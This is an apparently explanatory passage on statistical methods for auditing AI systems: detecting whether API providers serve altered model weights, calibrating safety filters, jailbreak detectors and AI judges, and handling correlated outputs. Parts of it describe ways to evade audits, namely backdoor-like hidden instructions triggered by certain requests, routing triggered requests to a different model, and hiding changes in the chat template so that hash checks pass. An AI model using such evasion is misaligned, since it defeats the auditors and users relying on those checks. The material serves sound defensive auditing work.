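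Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, the API answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

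Long completions are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues instead define k as the number of positions where two texts agree. This makes the test much more powerful, but the test can miss some differences completely. If one model writes AA or BB with equal probability and another writes AB or BA with equal probability, both models produce each letter equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero.

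To get a p-value, the auditor can pool the two sources' completions for each prompt, randomly reassign them to the two sources, and recompute the MMD. After m shuffles, the p-value is (1 + b)/(m + 1), where b is the number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the observed one. Gao and colleagues usually draw many pairs of fresh samples from the reference model instead, and count how often a pair's MMD is at least as large as the observed one. They also tried a permutation test, which had similar power. Their permutation test shuffles completions across prompts, which is fine if the auditor draws a new random prompt for every completion. If she instead sends every prompt exactly ten times, she should shuffle only within prompts, so that the shuffled data follow the same design.

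### Why the symmetry is credible, and what breaks it

The tests for contamination and sandbagging usually required assuming that a benchmark file was in random order or that a suspect model resembled the reference models. Here the symmetry comes from how language models generate text, with fresh random numbers for each completion. If the same model, with the same settings, answers a prompt 20 times in separate requests, every order of the 20 completions is equally likely.

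Caching breaks this symmetry because the provider stores an answer and returns it again when a similar request arrives. Ten copies of a stored answer are only one draw from the model, and they are far more alike than ten fresh completions, so the test may reject even if the weights are correct.

The model may also change while the auditor is sampling. Gao and colleagues aimed to query each endpoint (one provider's version of one model) within 24 hours, but some collections took several weeks because of rate limits and failed requests. If the provider updates the model during sampling, the sample mixes outputs from two models. The test might then reject even though the current model is the one that was evaluated, or miss a recent change.

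The auditor also has to match the settings and the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's prompt. The default template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date, but the APIs' reported counts of tokens (word pieces) didn't fit it, so Gao and colleagues used an older template. With the wrong template, they might have flagged providers that were serving the right model.

An outside auditor of a closed model has no reference weights to sample from, so she has to save completions during the safety evaluation and compare them with new ones later.

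### What an audit of 31 endpoints found

With 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes at the 5% level. The power varied a lot between models:

| Model | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization | Watermark | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
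| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

These completions were 50 tokens long. APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. The test still always detected a replacement from outside the Llama family. For Llama 3 8B, increasing the completions per prompt from 10 to 50 raised the power to detect 8-bit quantization from 30% to 96%.

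In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched Meta's published weights at either full or half precision. For each endpoint, they ran the test on ten samples at the 1% level, at a cost of at most a dollar per test. They flagged the endpoint if at least five of the ten tests rejected. By Markov's inequality, this rule flags a faithful endpoint at most 2% of the time, so we expect fewer than one false alarm among 31 endpoints. They flagged 11, including all four from Amazon Bedrock and all four from Perplexity.

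Passing the audit is weaker evidence. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. (One of the paper's authors co-founded the company, which did not see the results before publication.) When Gao and colleagues applied 8-bit quantization themselves, the audit always detected it in Llama 3 70B but never in Llama 3 8B.

An endpoint can fail the audit without being worse than the original model. Fireworks AI's endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of a set of coding tasks, about the same as the full-precision reference (67%). Perplexity's endpoint for the same model also failed, and solved only 6%. Neither score measures safety. A provider could make a model safer by training it to refuse more harmful requests, and the test would flag that change too. The sensible response to a rejection is to repeat the safety evaluation on the served model.

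### Tolerating small changes

Richter and colleagues test for a change in one behavior, such as toxicity, rather than for any change in the text. A scoring function rates each answer for that behavior from 0 to 1. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new distributions of scores is at most ε, a tolerance the auditor chooses. With ε = 0, any change in the distribution of scores violates the null hypothesis.

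The test is a betting test of the kind described in the previous section, so the auditor can stop whenever she likes. For each prompt, let b be the original model's score and b′ the current model's. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, looks for a pattern that separates the two, and the auditor multiplies her evidence by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Richter and colleagues define the distance as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of this type can achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the bet is fair or worse.

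The researchers removed the safety training from three models in stages and ran the test with ε = 0. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

For the five copies trained on ordinary tasks, they set the tolerance ε to 0.0038, their estimate of how much the original model's toxicity scores shift when its sampling settings change. The test detected all five copies in every run. Detection rates fell at higher tolerances, as they should.

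Choosing ε is difficult because the distance has no everyday meaning. A regulator can't easily translate 0.0038 into a number of additional toxic answers. The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the altered models, the estimate was still rising after Richter and colleagues had used every prompt in their dataset. The test also doesn't distinguish improvements from other changes. In another experiment, it flagged a replacement model that was better at translation.

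To show that the model has barely changed, the auditor would have to reject the claim that the distance is more than ε, as in a non-inferiority test. She could never do this for ε = 0, because no finite sample rules out a very small difference.

### Shuffle the answers, not the similarities

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a related test for any change to a prompt or a model. They draw k answers before the change and k after it, and turn each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). The test statistic uses these embeddings to compare how similar the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new answers.

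The validity of this test depends on what the auditor shuffles. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes permuting the two sets of similarities and assumes that these are exchangeable. The similarities aren't exchangeable, because each answer contributes to many of them. The 2025 paper acknowledges this, and its algorithm shuffles the 2k answers and recomputes all the similarities each time. This gives an exact test if the answers are exchangeable.

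Shuffling the similarities instead of the answers can give a very different p-value. Suppose k is 20 and the change has no effect, but one of the 40 answers has a similarity of 0 to all the others, while the others have a similarity of 1 to each other. If this odd answer is among the new ones, all 190 similarities among the original answers are 1, but 20 of the 400 similarities between the groups are 0. Shuffling the 590 similarities would put all 20 zeros in the between-group set only about 4 times in 10,000, so the change looks highly significant. Shuffling the answers gives the correct p-value, 0.5, because the odd answer is equally likely to be in either group. If the model gives such an answer once in 40 attempts on average, this scenario alone would cause a false alarm about 19% of the time.

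The corrected test can still have low power. Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4 and found only two significantly different. Their conference poster lists p-values from 0.10 to 0.67 for the other six. One of these was GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, so the test could have missed a drastic substitution.

The choice of embedding also affects the test's result. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues told a model to act as a doctor or in one of three other medical roles. None of the four roles changed the answers significantly with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with three other embeddings. Rauba and colleagues found that medical roles did not significantly change larger models' answers and suggest that these models are more robust, but the test may simply have been insensitive.

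### Comparing the weights

An auditor who can see both models' weights can look for a shared origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights.

The symmetry arises because reordering the hidden units inside a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the model computes. Developers choose the starting weights at random without favoring any position, and standard training methods treat all positions alike. A trained model A is therefore exactly as probable as a copy of A with its units in a different order. If model B started from its own random weights, A should resemble B no more closely than the reordered copies do. Ranking A's similarity to B among the similarities of 99 reordered copies to B gives an exact p-value, which can be as low as 1%.

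A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and checks whether the partners are in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 21 models with the same architecture and got p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for related pairs, though the formula behind these p-values is only approximate. Both versions identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens.

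These tests make no assumptions about how B's developer trained it, so a dishonest developer can't cause a false positive. But the developer can hide a copy by reordering its units. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose another test, which also works for models with different architectures. It matches the units twice, using two sets of activations that a reordering should change in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They have no proof that the test's output is a valid p-value, but for 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. This is reassuring for a 5% threshold, but not for much stricter ones.

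Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the two models are related, which helps to rule out a complete substitution. It doesn't show that they are the same model, because a copy that someone has retrained to comply with harmful requests is still closely related to the original.

### Changes that the test prompts don't reveal

Any test based on outputs is limited to the prompts the auditor tries. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden instruction in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to misbehave whenever a request contained a certain trigger. The altered system always made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary test tasks, but 81% of its outputs were harmful on 58 requests with the trigger.

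Su and colleagues prove a general limit on how well a test can distinguish an altered system from the original using N samples. Let s be the largest gap between the probabilities the two systems assign to any set of outputs, averaged over the auditor's prompts. The test's power (its chance of flagging the altered system) can exceed its false-positive rate (its chance of flagging the original) by at most N × s. If s is zero, more samples don't help. If the change affects only one request in 10,000 and the auditor draws 250 requests at random, power can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

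Many real changes affect unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B briefly on programming examples and detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Su and colleagues compared only decisions, so a test of complete texts like Gao's might have detected their hidden instruction even without the trigger. But a provider could send every request with the trigger to a different model and all others to the original, and no test of the outputs could detect this without the trigger.

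Su and colleagues recommend checking the system's identity directly. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each component, such as the weights, the system prompt and the tools. An auditor compares these with the hashes of the running system. This check requires no samples, but it also flags harmless edits, and it covers only the components on the list. When Su and colleagues put the hidden instruction in the chat template, which was not on their list, every hash matched even though 86% of the outputs on triggered requests were harmful. The auditor also needs some assurance that the hashes come from the system that answers users' requests.

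## Can the false alarms of a safety filter or an AI judge be bounded in advance?

Some users will ask a model for harmful things, so developers often add a safety filter, a classifier that gives each request a suspicion score and blocks the request if the score is above a threshold. A filter that blocks many harmless requests drives users away, so developers want to limit these false alarms before launch. They can do this by ranking scores, without knowing how the classifier works.

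### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the developer has a calibration set of 100 harmless requests and accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%. She sorts their scores from smallest to largest and puts the threshold at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The filter blocks any request that scores above the 91st smallest score. It therefore blocks a new harmless request only if that request ranks among the ten highest of all 101. If the new request is exchangeable with the calibration requests, the probability of that is 10/101, or 9.9%. (This is the same as blocking requests whose conformal p-value is at most 0.10.) With the 90th smallest score as the threshold, the probability would be 11/101, which is slightly too high.

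Stricter limits need more data, at least 99 harmless requests for a limit of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tried this on email. They calibrated three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target of 1%, and compared the result with the common practice of tuning the threshold on a validation set:

| Classifier | False alarms, tuned | Malicious or spam emails caught, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Malicious or spam emails caught, conformal |
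|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three classifiers, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the unwanted emails. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many emails were tied, and any threshold must flag either all the emails with the same score or none of them. The next lower threshold would have caused 1.5% false alarms. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o with random sampling, they got 105 different scores, and the filter caught 73.2% of the unwanted emails with 0.5% false alarms.

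Calibration only sets a threshold on the classifier's existing scores, so it doesn't make the classifier any better at telling good emails from bad ones. The developer has to recalibrate whenever she changes the model or its prompt.

### An unlucky calibration set

Like other conformal error rates, the 9.9% is an average over possible calibration sets. The rate for the developer's actual set will differ somewhat, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

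We can work out how different. The threshold is the tenth-largest calibration score. The filter's true false-alarm rate is therefore above some level x exactly when fewer than ten of the 100 calibration scores fall in the top x of all harmless scores. If the calibration requests are independent draws and there are no ties, the number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so

P(false-alarm rate > x) = P(Binomial(100, x) ≤ 9).

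For x = 10% this is 45%, so the developer has nearly an even chance of exceeding her limit. For x = 15% it is 5.5%.

The share of harmless requests that pass the filter follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with an average of 91/101. The false-alarm rate therefore lies between about 5% and 16% in 95% of cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the general formula for this distribution.

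A larger calibration set narrows the range, to about 8% to 12% with 1,000 requests. The developer can also choose a higher threshold. If she uses the 96th smallest of 100 scores, the chance that her true false-alarm rate is above 10% falls to 2.4%. The filter will then block about 5% of harmless requests on average, but it will also miss more harmful ones. These calculations require i.i.d. data, not just exchangeable data, as the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states.

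Bista and colleagues saw the same effect when they recalibrated BERT on smaller samples. With 100 emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so it exceeded the 1% target for some samples. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They recommend at least 1,000 emails.

### An average over users

The guarantee also averages over everyone who uses the filter. Suppose 95% of harmless requests are in English, and the filter blocks 8% of the harmless English requests and 48% of the harmless requests in other languages. The overall false alarm rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 48% = 10%, so the filter meets its target despite blocking nearly half of the harmless requests that aren't in English.

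This can happen by accident. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a multilingual filter. Its developers had translated only the harmful training examples, so the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. If 2% of the traffic had been in Chinese, blocking all of it would have added only two percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate. The developers fixed the problem by translating harmless examples too.

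Topics can be affected in the same way. *HaloGuard* separates false alarms on ordinary requests from those on harmless requests close to a forbidden subject, such as questions about chemical safety or the history of terrorism. Such borderline requests are rare in a sample of ordinary traffic, so a filter could block most chemistry teachers' questions and still have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

As with the labels in a prediction set, the remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this requires more data. *HaloGuard* covers 46 languages besides English, so a 1% limit for each would require at least 4,554 harmless requests, or 46,000 with the 1,000 per group that Bista and colleagues recommend. Splitting each language by topic would multiply these totals. The developer also has to think of the groups in advance.

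### An audit of five jailbreak detectors

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) measured false alarms in five classifiers that developers use to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) scored paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. With their default thresholds, they rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

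The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections designed to include harmless requests that look harmful, so the rates for ordinary traffic are probably much lower. These numbers are still useful to people who write about crime or teach chemistry, because their harmless requests may also look harmful.

Punjabi then calibrated a threshold for each prompt, assuming that a harmless prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases. After calibration, false alarm rates ranged from 11% to 23%. The worst classifiers improved substantially, but the lowest calibrated rate is higher than the lowest default rate, so calibration probably made at least one classifier stricter.

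As a result, the five classifiers caught far fewer of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their detection rates fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 still caught 42%, but the other four caught only 10–14%. Because those four also rejected at least 11% of harmless prompts, they did about as well as a filter that blocks requests at random.

The likely reason is that the same symmetry holds for harmful prompts. A request for help with a bomb and its paraphrases are all dangerous, so a good classifier gives them all high scores. If the threshold for a prompt comes from its own paraphrases, the original will rarely stand out, and the filter will block it about as often as it blocks a harmless prompt. A test like this can detect unusual wording relative to the paraphrases, but that doesn't establish whether the prompt is harmful.

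### Is a prompt exchangeable with its paraphrases?

The symmetry is doubtful for harmless prompts too, because a person wrote the original and a machine wrote the paraphrases. Suppose the original asks how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and all nine paraphrases say "close" or "terminate". If the original always gets the highest score of the ten, its p-value is 1/10, and a filter that tests at the 10% level blocks it every time.

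Paraphrasing can also cause the opposite error. Suppose each paraphrase is equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others. The original's score then tends to fall in the middle, because every paraphrase started from the original. It is higher than all nine paraphrases' scores only one time in 512, instead of one time in ten.

Punjabi's own data are evidence against the assumption. The ranks were far from evenly distributed, and the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions of p-values was 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the classifier. Tied scores might explain some of this, which an auditor can check by breaking the ties at random. Unless ties account for the gap, the exact guarantee doesn't apply to these prompts.

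An auditor could create the symmetry by having a machine write ten versions of a request in the same way and picking one at random as the test prompt. But the result would then apply only to machine-written prompts, and users mostly write their own. The default false-alarm rates of 5% to 92% are simple counts, so they don't depend on the symmetry.

### Limiting missed harms

A filter that blocks 10% of all requests at random satisfies a 10% limit on false alarms but misses 90% of the harmful requests. The limit doesn't apply to misses because the calibration set contains no harmful requests. An attacker who learns to disguise phishing emails will lower the detection rate without changing the false-alarm rate, so the guarantee still holds even if the filter no longer catches those emails.

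To limit misses, the developer has to calibrate on harmful cases. With 100 of them and a limit of 10%, she blocks every request that scores at or above the tenth smallest harmful score. The filter then misses a new harmful request only if its score is among the ten lowest of the 101. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this procedure for a robot that handles an open bottle. The researchers collect runs that ended in a spill and set the threshold from the spill risk that the robot's model had predicted for the movement that caused each spill. When the predicted risk of a planned movement reaches the threshold, a backup controller takes over.

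A single threshold may not satisfy both limits. Suppose that keeping false alarms within their limit means blocking only requests that score above 0.7, but catching enough harmful requests means blocking everything from 0.4 upwards. The developer then needs a better classifier or has to send requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7 to a human reviewer.

Exchangeability is also much harder to defend for harmful requests than for the robot's spills, because attackers try new wordings until one gets past the filter. Future attacks are then not like another draw from the collection of past ones, and the limit on misses no longer holds.

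### Intervals for an AI judge's ratings

Researchers also use language models as judges to rate answers or decide whether an attack succeeded. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), almost every paper on jailbreaks reports a success rate from an automated judge rather than from people. The evaluator wants to know how much the judge's verdicts differ from those people would give.

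For ratings, an evaluator can put a conformal interval around the AI judge's score. She collects 100 answers that people have already rated, computes the size of the judge's error on each, and takes the 91st smallest. If that error is 0.8 points and the judge rates a new answer 3.5, the interval is 2.7 to 4.3. It contains the human rating with at least 90% probability, provided the new answer is exchangeable with the 100 rated ones.

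*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine more refined versions of this method. For summaries, the "true" rating was the average of three human ratings, and most versions gave intervals that contained it close to 90% of the time. On four small sets of about 200 reasoning problems each, many versions fell short, and the worst one's intervals contained the true rating only 69% of the time before the researchers adjusted them to whole ratings.

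Small samples alone can't explain the 69%, although Sheng and colleagues suggest that they led to poor calibration. The conformal guarantee holds on average for any sample size, and the researchers averaged over 30 random splits of the data, so some condition of the guarantee must have failed. For example, the methods may have fitted their interval models to the same examples they used for calibration.

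The methods that reached 90% coverage on the reasoning problems often gave intervals too wide to be useful. One method's intervals averaged 3.82 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, which rules out almost nothing. *CS-WCP* (2026) recommends treating such a wide range of possible verdicts as an abstention, and warns that coverage doesn't show that a judge is accurate or unbiased. If the human raters prefer long answers, for example, the intervals will reflect that preference.

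### Judges that abstain

Other methods let the judge decide only the clearer cases. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, have a judge choose the better of two answers. They ask twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the two probabilities, which cancels some of the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. The closer the average is to 50%, the more uncertain the verdict. They then accept verdicts up to the highest level of uncertainty for which, on the calibration set,

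number of errors ≤ a × number of accepted verdicts − 1.

For example, with a = 10% and 500 accepted verdicts, the judge may disagree with the human preference on at most 49 of them.

On the MT-Bench benchmark, the judges disagreed with people in 22% to 27% of all comparisons. Among the verdicts that *SCOPE* accepted at the 10% level, the error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. But it accepted only 25% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 54% of the largest judge's. At the 5% level, it accepted less than 2% of the smallest judge's verdicts.

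*SCOPE* presents the 10% limit as an exact guarantee under exchangeability, but this is not true for every judge. Suppose a judge guesses at random and its uncertainty is unrelated to whether it is right. In about one calibration set in a thousand, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct by chance, which satisfies the rule. The method then accepts some new verdicts, and half of them are wrong. With nearly all other calibration sets it accepts nothing, so half of all the verdicts it accepts are wrong. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even though the method fits the threshold only to the calibration cases. This probably matters little for a judge with informative uncertainty scores and 1,000 calibration cases, as in the experiments, but the guarantee is still only approximate.

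*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends abstention to choices among 5 to 20 answers. A conformal step first produces a shortlist that contains the human favorite with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains, using a threshold that keeps its error rate on the shortlist below ε. With α and ε both set to 10%, accepted picks should match the human favorite at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This bound is meant to hold for most individual calibration sets, not just on average. But it also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the favorite more often when the judge is more confident. The paper's data support this assumption, but exchangeability doesn't imply it.

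### The same judge on a different dataset

Sheng, Badshah, Li and their colleagues all tested their methods by randomly splitting a dataset into a calibration half and a test half. This makes the two halves exchangeable, so good results show that a method works when its main assumption is true. An evaluator who calibrates a judge on chatbot conversations and then uses it on jailbreaks has no assurance that the assumption holds. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which conformal guarantees for structured model outputs did not transfer to a different dataset without re-verification.

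The human labels may also come from a very small group. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses three annotators from its research team, so its limit applies to disagreement with those three people.

Safety judges can perform very differently from one dataset to another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked harmfulness judges against 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges often did little better than chance when the attacked model, the type of attack and the kind of request varied. If such a judge's confidence scores stayed the same while its accuracy fell, a threshold calibrated to allow 10% errors could allow nearly 50%.

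The evaluator can check the judge's error rate on the new data by having people label a random sample of the verdicts it accepts. If 29 independently drawn verdicts are all correct, she can reject an error rate of 10% or more at the 5% level. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would pass this check only 23% of the time, so she should plan for a larger sample and allow a few errors.

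## When are a model's outputs too dependent on one another to be shuffled?

An evaluator who checks a judge on 29 accepted verdicts assumes she has 29 independent pieces of evidence. If all 29 concern answers to the same three prompts, she may have little more than three. Shuffling tests have the same problem, because it is easy to get thousands of closely related outputs from a language model.

### Ten variants of each template

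Suppose an evaluator compares how often a model breaks rules in office work and in programming. She writes 50 scenario templates for each and makes ten variants of every template by changing names and details, which gives her 500 outputs per condition. The null hypothesis is that both sets of templates come from the same population. Some templates lead to more rule-breaking than others, so two variants of one template tend to get similar scores, with a correlation of, say, 0.5.

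If m scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the scores were independent, the variance would be mσ². The correlation multiplies this by the factor in brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

Shuffling the 1,000 outputs one by one scatters the variants of each template across both groups. The shuffled differences then vary about as much as they would if the outputs were independent, but the standard deviation of the real difference is √5.5 ≈ 2.35 times as large. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the real difference is more than 1.96 shuffled standard deviations from zero, which is only 0.84 standard deviations of the real difference. The test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time.

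### Shared templates and repeated samples

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation between results on related problems in two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of each grade-school math problem by changing its details. For a small math model, results on two versions of the same problem correlated at about 0.74. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from 12 software projects, and for a typical AI system the correlation within a project was only about 0.034. Reading tests may fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* notes that DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD all ask several questions about the same passage.

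Repeated samples of one prompt share its difficulty, so their scores tend to be correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had models with search tools attempt the same questions up to 64 times. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the correlation between two attempts at the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On the hardest GAIA questions, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. Because GPT-5 was more consistent, each additional attempt at a question provided less new information.

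The table shows the false-positive rates these correlations imply for a nominal 5% test that shuffles individual outputs. The rates apply when the two conditions use different projects, questions or templates, and there are many of each.

| What the outputs share | Correlation | False positives, 10 outputs per group | False positives, 40 outputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | 0.034 | 9% | 20% |
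| Hard agent task (GPT-4o) | 0.30 | 31% | 58% |
| Template in the example above | 0.50 | 40% | 67% |
| Math problem template | 0.74 | 48% | 72% |

Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that treating every output as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one experiment more than a hundredfold. The estimate would have stayed the same, so a reader would have had trouble spotting the mistake.

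Evaluators don't always state which unit their published results count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal, but Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful *responses*, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the card.

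### Turns, steps and leftovers

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that makes a false claim in one turn may defend it in later turns. An agent that misreads a file early may act on the mistake for the rest of the run.

Dependent outputs can also invalidate betting tests. Take the earlier bet against a claim of 90% accuracy, which multiplies the evidence by 3 after each failure and by 7/9 after each success. Suppose every conversation has three turns, and the model gets all three wrong in 10% of conversations and all three right in the rest. The claim is true, but there is a 10% chance that the first conversation alone brings the evidence to 27, so the test's false-positive rate is at least 10% instead of at most 5%. The auditor can fix this by placing one bet per conversation, for example on whether the model gets a randomly chosen turn right.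 *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) likewise proposes a sequential test that decides whether to stop only after complete episodes.

Separate runs can affect each other too. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent in the institute's cyber tests left behind instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used. Casheekar and Tangirala reproduced the mechanism with scripted actions. The first run in each pair asked a service to change a stored value after a short delay. When both runs used the same service, the first changed the second's score in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for the change and then reset the service. The researchers built in the delays, so the experiment doesn't show how common the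 problem is.

Some evaluations already prevent one run from affecting the next. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies whether agents save flattering falsehoods to their files and repeat them later. Files may pass from the first chat to a follow-up within a run, but the researchers restore a clean baseline before the next run. Live search results can still vary between runs, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out. If an evaluator tests one condition on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a new web page that gives away the answer may affect all of Tuesday's runs. Outputs also become dependent if a service returns stored answers instead of generating new ones.

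### Requests that share a server

Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, an answer can depend on other people's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), nearly all model services give inconsistent answers mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, varies.

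Rounding can have a large effect on a score. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of batch size, number of processors and processor type (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025). With a common low-precision number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, it was about 1 point. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated the variation. If all 30 AIME answers were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would also be about 9 points, so rounding added a lot of noise but didn't necessarily push the answers in a common direction.

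Refusals are more stable. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) initially found that changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety labels for three small models. A manual review showed that most of these changes were scoring errors, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate before manual review ranged from 0% to 2.39%. An error of 0.16% hardly matters when two conditions differ by ten percentage points, but it is larger than a harm rate of one in a thousand.

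Evaluators who run their own servers can prevent these changes with software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases, 22 labels changed under standard software and none under this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in another serving program. With such software, 20 repeats of a prompt at temperature zero will give 20 identical answers, which count as one observation. Evaluators who depend on someone else's server can mix the two conditions in random order, so that the server's busy hours don't all fall on one condition.

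### Shuffling whole templates

In the example with 100 templates, the evaluator can get a valid test by averaging the scores of each template's ten variants and shuffling the 100 averages. If the office and programming templates are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, this test is exact, however strongly a template's variants depend on one another.

The test also reflects how little information the variants add. The evaluator's 500 outputs per condition carry only as much information as 500/5.5, or about 91, independent outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 templates would carry no more information than 50/0.5 = 100 independent outputs, even if each template had unlimited variants.

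A better design uses every template in both conditions, if the comparison allows it. To test whether a warning changes the model's behavior, the evaluator randomly picks five of the ten variants of each of the 100 templates and adds the warning to those. Differences between templates cancel out, and if the warning has the same effect everywhere, the variance of the estimated effect is 11 times lower than if she had given the warning to 50 whole templates. To compute the p-value, she reshuffles the warning labels within each template, as in the original draw. Statisticians call this a restricted permutation, because it uses only some of the possible orders.

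This last test shuffles single outputs and is exact even though they are correlated, because its symmetry comes from the random assignment of the warning. Correlated outputs therefore invalidate a shuffle only if the shuffle ignores how the evaluator drew the items or assigned the conditions.

### The price of having few templates

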